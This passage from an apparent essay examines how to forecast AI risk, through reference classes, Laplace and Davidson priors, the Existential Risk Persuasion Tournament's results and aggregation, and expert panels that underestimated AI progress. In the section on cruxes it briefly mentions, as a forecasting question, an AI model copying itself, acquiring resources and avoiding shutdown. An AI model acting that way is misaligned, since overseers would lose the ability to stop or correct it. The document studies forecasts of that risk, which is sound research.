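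Calibration, unlike clarity, can only be judged over a set of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events and 20 of them happen, which is perfect calibration. But suppose 190 of the questions were about politics, where 12 events happened (6%), and 10 were about new technologies, where 8 happened (80%). A laboratory that relied on the overall record would be badly misled when this forecaster gave 10% to a new AI development. The record supports a new forecast only if the new question resembles the earlier ones, so people judging forecasters face the reference class problem too.

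*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. This helps to explain why tournaments can succeed without solving the problem. A tournament forecaster who chooses a poor class for one question may choose a good one for the next, but the laboratory needs a good class for the one decision it faces.

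The tournament evidence therefore refutes the strongest form of scepticism, at least for questions like those in the tournaments. People can put informative probabilities on whether a war will start within months. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether this holds for forecasts several years ahead, because participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Keynes was partly concerned with events twenty years away. Tetlock's nuclear experts did well over an even longer period, but on a topic with a long history and a fixed list of countries.

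### Laplace's rule and the starting date

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that seems to need almost no information. Assume that success has the same unknown chance each year and that, before the first year, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of failing again the year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for *m* years, most of the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is therefore:

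*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose the laboratory uses this rule to estimate the chance that AI will surpass the best humans in every field within ten years of 2026.

| Count failures from | Reason for starting there | Years without success | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | Machines began to take over human work in the Industrial Revolution | 266 | 3.6% |
| 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 12% |
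| 2012 | Success in image recognition set off the boom in deep neural networks | 14 | 40% |

The highest estimate is 11 times the lowest, even though each starting date is defensible and nobody disputes that AI fell short of this level in all of those years.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to improve on this method. He used a similar target, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His model keeps Laplace's assumption that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. With trials counted from 1956 to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036.

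Davidson considered that too high, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 91% chance of succeeding within a decade. With months as the trials instead of years, the figure is 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, the version of the model that he mostly uses gives:

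*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop and technologies that transformed work and society. For the first class, he listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

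With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for the ten years after 2026 is 1.7% counting from 1760, 2.6% from 1956 and 3.1% from 2012. The starting date now matters much less, but the answer depends heavily on the first-year chance. Counting from 1956, a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.9% and 1 in 100 gives 5.6%. The first-year chance is chosen by comparing AI with past technologies, so the disagreement is now about which ones it resembles.

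The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% when each calendar year was a trial. It rose to 8% when he measured trials by researchers' work and to 15% when he measured them by computing power. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years ahead would contain many more trials than the same number of past years.

The model also leaves out how close AI researchers are to success, so a year in which AI systems do much of a programmer's work counts the same as a year in which they could barely play draughts. Davidson lists this as a weakness and describes the result as a starting point to adjust using other evidence. Adjusting it means reasoning about the particulars of AI, which the method was designed to avoid.

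### Averaging over reference classes

Davidson's central estimate combined his models, giving 30% of the initial weight each to calendar time, researchers' work and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that such AI can never be built. The result was about an 8% chance of such AI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%, and he acknowledged setting the weights by intuition.

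The error identity applies to reference classes as well as advisers, so a laboratory that would otherwise pick one class arbitrarily should prefer the mean of the three estimates in the table, 19%.

But a laboratory has a limited number of advisers, while anyone can invent another reference class and change the mean without learning anything new about AI. Someone who expects rapid progress might add a count that starts in 2022, when chatbots based on large language models reached the public. That class gives 67% and raises the mean to 31%. A sceptic might instead add a count that starts in 1642, when Blaise Pascal began work on a mechanical calculator, and lower the mean to 15%.

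Updating the weight on each class by how well it fits the past, as Davidson does, reduces this freedom. Laplace's rule, applied from 1956, gave only a 1.4% chance that AI researchers would go 70 years without success. With a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, the figure is 81%. If the two assumptions started with equal weight, the second would now have 98% of the total.

The record of failure is much less useful for choosing between more reasonable assumptions. Seventy years of failure had a 59% probability if the first-year chance was 1 in 100, and a 93% probability if it was 1 in 1,000. If these two assumptions started with equal weight, they would now have weights of 39% and 61%. The evidence barely distinguishes between them, although the first gives a forecast six times as high as the second.

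Averaging over reference classes therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to choose the classes and their weights. It does make the forecast less sensitive to a mistake about any one class, and listing the classes lets other people see which choices matter. Reporting only the 19% hides the most useful information, which is the range of estimates, from 3.6% to 40%.

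### The dispute over outside views

Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means starting from the particulars of the case. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on the distinction. For example, people planning a project tend to underestimate how long it will take, and looking at how long similar projects took can correct this.

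In 2008, Robin Hanson used farming and industry as a reference class for advanced AI, which he treated as their possible successor. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, and if the pattern continued, another great acceleration might follow. The argument draws on real economic history, but on only a few transitions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects such arguments as "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits its conclusion. He accepts that the outside view works when there are a dozen or so past cases that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another, as in predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping. But he thinks that choosing one of a hundred possible classes for a forecast twenty years ahead amounts to assuming the answer.

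Critics replied with examples of successful long-range outside views. People had repeatedly predicted that shortages of coal, food or oil would end economic growth, and a forecaster who looked only at earlier periods would have correctly expected growth to continue. Yudkowsky suspected the critics of picking cases where the future resembled the past. He pointed to nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which some people foresaw by thinking about the technology itself. Both sides chose their examples after knowing the outcomes, so neither list shows which method is more reliable.

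Yudkowsky's test is useful for rejecting a narrow reference class that AI clearly doesn't fit, but a very loose class can pass it easily. The steam engine, antibiotics and the moon landing, for example, differ so much from one another that AI may not stand out among them. Such a class can still support a forecast, but the forecast's range should be very wide.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Most of the evidence that made the term respectable was about reference classes. Kokotajlo thinks all these methods have their uses but wants people to name the one they are using, so that evidence for one isn't mistaken for evidence for another. The same concern applies to Karnofsky's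 cluster thinking, where a sense that an argument sounds like science fiction could count as a perspective. That sense may deserve some weight, but studies of reference classes don't show how much.

One defence of reference classes is that the tennis objection should also apply to forecasting tournaments. Nearly every geopolitical question allows several classes, yet the Good Judgment Project's forecasters did better when they reported using reference classes. A second defence is that a rough outside view only needs to be better than what people would otherwise do, which may be to trust a vivid story. Both are good reasons for a laboratory to look at several classes before estimating the effects of a delay, but they don't show that an estimate for AI will be as accurate as one for an election.

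### Whether AI extinction forecasts should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower case than von Mises did. They largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they argue that governments shouldn't use current estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because forecasters can't justify those estimates to a sceptic.

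Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might estimate AI risk. The first is to use past cases, but they think that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, which have no comparable theory. The third is to trust the forecaster's judgment because of a good record. They argue that a good record of predicting elections would be no special reason to trust a forecaster who predicted that aliens were about to land.

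They also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take around a trillion forecasts for the forecaster without that limit to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

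That number depends heavily on the set-up. Only 1% of the questions test the difference between the two forecasters, and luck affects their scores a great deal because they answer different questions. Suppose both answer the same questions, all about unrelated events with true probabilities between 0 and 1%. The better forecaster's average advantage is about 0.000033 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006, so about 800 questions would be enough to tell them apart. Researchers could therefore test whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general, but they would still have to assume that the result applies to extinction from AI. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is thus another case of the reference class problem.

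Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that aggregation helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study AI safety or take up forecasting, which could raise the average risk estimate. They acknowledge reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find those less persuasive. The formula for correlated errors supports their doubt about aggregation, but it doesn't show that the bias is upward.

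They give another, weaker reason to expect inflated estimates. Scoring rules reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of the possible probabilities, which can be much higher than the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 4% are equally likely to be the right figure. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.4%. For someone comparing expected losses, 1.4% is the correct figure, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

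Defenders of these forecasts reply that a government that calls a risk negligible is also making a forecast, just a vaguer one. Numbers also let people track how opinions change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. That is a good argument for publishing probabilities, though the invasion question resolved within weeks.

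Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a figure optimistic if it were about a thousand times lower. So a probability may make the size of a risk clear but not whether the risk is acceptable.

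The strongest reply came from a reader, who pointed out that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, their claim needs justification too. They place the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, and prefer policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. That is a reasonable political principle for a government, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

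This argument also has less force for an AI laboratory deciding whether to delay its own model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, who don't need to justify each choice to the public in the same way. The laboratory can use a rough probability if it recognizes how much the figure depends on the choice of reference class. It doesn't need to settle whether 0.9% or 5.6% is right if the case for delay holds at both. If the case holds only at 5.6%, the laboratory has to judge which figure is right, and it can't check that judgment against any forecasting record.

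## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A laboratory that can't check its choice of reference class could ask many well-informed people how dangerous AI is and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to testing this idea with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The institute brought together superforecasters and people who had studied AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change, and paid them to forecast well and to persuade one another. At the end, the two groups' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight.

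### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants, but the institute's posts give different numbers for each group. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams, who did the same for pandemics, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures are almost certainly right, since Hadshar's results include forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Because 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, Williams's figures also imply dropout rates of 19% and 51%, the same rates that a reader quotes in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

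The economist Ezra Karger, who helped lead the project, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed and revised them in teams, with superforecasters and experts on separate teams. The institute next merged the teams so that each included both groups. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. They wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

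The institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the shorter-range questions. It also gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

To find experts, the institute contacted research laboratories, university departments and organizations that work on existential risk. It also posted a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the experts were early in their careers. For example, eight of the 14 experts on biological risks were graduate students.

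This recruitment probably favoured experts who were already worried. Karger points out that selection could also have worked the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned the project down because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, and their median is best read as the view of those who took part.

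### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

A bonus for accuracy about the year 2100 would motivate few people, so for its long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The organizers can check those predictions within days. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal was to assign accurate forecasters randomly to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median. If the teams can't communicate, each has to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, and the best way to do that should be to study the question carefully themselves.

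Karger reports an experiment that supports the method. Three groups of about 500 members of the public answered short-range questions. One group earned nothing for accuracy, one earned money for being close to the actual outcomes, and one for being close to superforecasters' predictions. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

But the experiment used questions on which superforecasters were known to be accurate, and people doubt their accuracy on AI extinction. Suppose the right figure is 3% and a forecaster correctly expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. The forecaster gets the best possible score by predicting 0.4%, even though that figure is wrong. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't detect an error that the whole target group shares.

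The XPT results show that reciprocal scores are hard to interpret. Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% overall but 0.088% for the top-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, it was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, these figures are a reason to favour the lower estimates.

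Hadshar mentions that superforecasters may have scored better than experts simply because they knew what their friends would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, and their advantage came entirely from being better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Karger and colleagues had warned that collusion could spoil reciprocal scoring, and long acquaintance could give people a similar advantage without collusion.

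The rewards also applied only to predictions of other people's answers. Participants gave their own long-range forecasts separately, and no payment depended on them. The tournament's best-known results are medians of these forecasts.

### What the two groups predicted

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

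| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural events, such as asteroid impacts | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |

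The two groups agreed about asteroid impacts, which have a usable base rate, but disagreed about AI and nuclear war, where choosing a reference class is much harder. The last row suggests that the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything or worse at handling small numbers.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how advanced AI would affect the world.

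People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. The dangers may be connected, since better AI could make biological weapons easier to build, or some people may be gloomier than others about everything. Karger says the data can't separate these explanations. If general gloom or optimism is responsible, each person's forecasts share an error across all topics, and a high estimate for pandemics doesn't independently support the same person's high estimate for AI.

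### Why so few people changed their minds

Persuasion had little effect on most questions. The clearest change was in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change. The test that made it look statistically significant treated the forecasts as independent, although participants had discussed them for months, and news about AI may also have influenced the experts. Half the experts also dropped out, so it is hard to say how much discussion would have changed the whole group's forecasts.

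People who hold different evidence, like the two who watched different coin tosses, should come closer to agreement once they share it. The XPT participants had four months and a financial reward for sharing what they knew, yet most of their disagreement remained. They were probably interpreting much the same evidence in different ways. If so, pooling their forecasts doesn't combine separate pieces of knowledge.

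Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people would be.

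Another possible explanation for the contrast between the long-range and short-range forecasts is that some participants expected AI progress to start slowly and then accelerate. They would agree with everyone else about the next two years and disagree sharply about 2100. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that it is hard to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve. The worried participants' mistake about other people's views fits the psychological explanation better, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about AI. The sceptics were just as unlikely to be held to account for their forecasts about 2100.

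Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more practical reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details of the original forecast. Others' notes were often hasty, and the teammates, about a dozen people, were mostly anonymous. Karger, who followed the discussions, found some exchanges excellent and others unproductive. In one unproductive exchange, an expert relied on the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinions.

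The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, published two independent reviews of the tournament's original report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). It later had the AI model Claude compare the reviewers' suggestions with the published paper. According to this comparison, *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers criticized how the institute combined forecasts, its confidence intervals and the lack of training for participants. They also asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether dropout had biased the results. The published paper kept the same aggregation method and added no analysis of dropout, but it conceded that the lack of anonymity may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

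The criticism of the confidence intervals matters most for anyone who wants to use the medians. The intervals show how much a group's median might have varied with a different sample of similar people, so they can be narrow even when the whole group is badly wrong.

### How the form of the question changed the answer

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The institute then gave the same people a list of eight to ten events with known probabilities, many of them very unlikely, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

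The survey introduced the list of events and the new format together, so it can't show which mattered more. Readers of the announcement disagreed. One thought people link percentages with everyday chances and odds with things like lotteries, while another suspected that the listed events had pulled the answers down. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They apparently meant that extinction was very unlikely and had no particular number in mind.

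Averaging does not remove any error the form caused, because everyone in the survey saw the same form. The public's 2% also shows that a new group's agreement with earlier estimates can be weak evidence that those estimates are right.

Superforecasters and AI experts are more used to small probabilities, so the form of the question may affect them much less. But the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group when Karger gave the interview in 2024. A reader pointed out that even a much weaker effect would matter. If a different form lowered the experts' answers by a factor of eight and did not change the superforecasters', the groups' disagreement about extinction from AI would disappear.

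### The first 38 answers

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

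Aggregation improved accuracy, as the earlier evidence suggested it would. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. If scores followed a normal curve, that gain would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, a laboratory that compared the median only with a typical participant would have overestimated how much the tournament improved on extending the trend.

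Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
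| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have corrected this error, since even the most favourable weights would have given the Olympiad result less than a one-in-eleven chance. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all of them, so these results are weaker evidence of the experts' superiority than four independent results would be.

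The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Both groups again erred in the same direction, this time by predicting too much progress.

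The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would help to show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Predicting AI progress correctly also doesn't settle whether people will lose control of AI, though a laboratory might still prefer the AI experts because they were less surprised by that progress. Karger noted before these results came in that even among experts, people who expected different near-term trends in AI spending didn't differ much in their views of the risk.

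One reader of the 2023 announcement observed that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, which had both done well in recent forecasting contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and had been chosen partly because someone had noticed it. This comparison supports higher risk estimates and the reciprocal scores support lower ones, but neither is strong enough evidence to decide how to weight the two groups.

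More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The search for a question that would settle the dispute

Participants in the XPT may have spread their effort over too many topics to understand one another's views on AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project on AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

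Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, discussed it online and held video calls. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

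The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

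The sceptics' answers show why the effect was so small. They gave this finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If *x* is the sceptics' estimate after a negative answer, then:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

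This gives *x* = 0.09%. The answer the sceptics expected would therefore barely change their view, and only the answer they considered very unlikely would change it much. A negative answer would make the concerned group less worried, but not nearly enough to reach 0.09%.

The institute acknowledges that better questions may exist, and that several answers supporting the same conclusion could have a larger effect than any one of them. It also found that, for both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Members of each group may therefore be partly following one another, which would make their errors more correlated.

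The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, which included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. They differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

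Some of this difference came from how the groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group was more willing to follow such arguments, and started from the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. This resembles the contrast between cluster thinking and sequence thinking, though one reader objected that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory. A laboratory therefore can't treat cluster thinking as a neutral way to settle the dispute, because using it means distrusting long arguments, which is one of the points on which the groups disagree.

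### One number from two camps

Suppose the laboratory wants a single estimate from these 22 people. It can start from the two final medians, 20% and 0.12%. Their arithmetic mean is 10%. To take the geometric mean of the odds instead, the laboratory converts each probability into odds, multiplies the two together and takes the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. If the laboratory would delay its model whenever the risk was above 5%, it would delay if it used the arithmetic mean and go ahead if it used the geometric mean, even though the forecasts are the same. The choice of rule matters much less when the groups' forecasts are closer together. For the XPT's 3% and 0.38%, the arithmetic mean gives 1.7% and the geometric mean gives 1.1%.

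The median doesn't avoid the problem. With 11 people on each side and no overlap between them, it falls between the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. Adding one person to either group would move it to the edge of that group's range. In the XPT, pooling the AI extinction forecasts of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts would put the median on a superforecaster's answer even if every expert had given a higher one. The result would depend on how many people of each kind the institute had recruited.

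Which mean is better depends on why the groups disagree. The table shows each mean's squared error for three possible values of the right figure.

| If the right figure is | Arithmetic mean (10%) | Geometric mean of odds (1.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0099 | 0.0335 |
| 2% | 0.0065 | 0.00001 |
| 0.12% | 0.0099 | 0.0003 |

If exactly one group is right, and each is equally likely to be, the laboratory should use the arithmetic mean, as with the five advisers. The first and last rows average 0.0099 for the arithmetic mean and 0.0169 for the geometric mean. But if one group has overestimated the risk and the other has underestimated it by a similar factor, the true risk is near the value in the middle row, and the geometric mean is far better.

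The 2023 project fits the first description better. Its participants understood one another but still held two different accounts of how the world changes, which looks more like a choice between rival theories than random error around a common answer. The geometric mean also depends heavily on how close the sceptics' figure is to zero. If they had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.17%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at 10%. Given the survey of the public, it would be unwise to let a decision depend on the difference between two such small numbers.

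The arithmetic mean has its own weakness, because the sceptics' figure barely affects it and it depends on the weight given to each side. Giving the concerned group 10% of the weight produces a mean of 2.1%, and giving it 90% produces 18%. The resolved questions provide no basis for choosing between these weights. Karger adds that the truth needn't lie between the two groups' figures, since both could be wrong in the same direction, as they were about the Olympiad.

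The XPT supports taking the median on ordinary short-range questions, where it clearly improved on the typical participant. When a group has split into two camps, the combined number mostly reflects the choices of whoever combines the forecasts. A combined figure of 10% can also hide that hardly anyone holds that view. A laboratory would learn more from both camps' medians.

Karger recommends that people facing a decision work it out once with the superforecasters' figure and once with the experts', to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they don't need to decide which group to believe, but if it does, they should be less confident in the decision. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, mentions that the answer did change in the economist Matt Clancy's study of whether the benefits of science outweigh its risks.

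Hadshar reports that the two XPT groups, despite their different estimates, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different existential risks. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. In all these questions, the money or time had to go to reducing existential risk. A laboratory considering a delay has to weigh that risk against the harm from losing its lead, and people who agree on how to divide a safety budget may still disagree about that tradeoff.

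## Errors that forecasters of AI progress have shared

The shared underestimate of AI progress in the XPT could have been bad luck, since only a few of the tournament's AI questions had resolved. Larger sets of AI forecasts have since resolved, and most of the people who made them also underestimated progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to collect forecasts about AI that people could later check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations who answer new questions every month. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part.

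In summer 2025, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity, about seven times its share at the time, and assist with 18% of US working hours, about four times as many as at the time. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. So any underestimate came from people who already expected AI to bring large changes.

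In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

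The same wave included a question about METR's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person takes to do them. When the survey opened, the best model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The time horizon had already doubled and was close to the level the panel had expected after eight months.

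### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August. The table combines his figures with LEAP's. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematical problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

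| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
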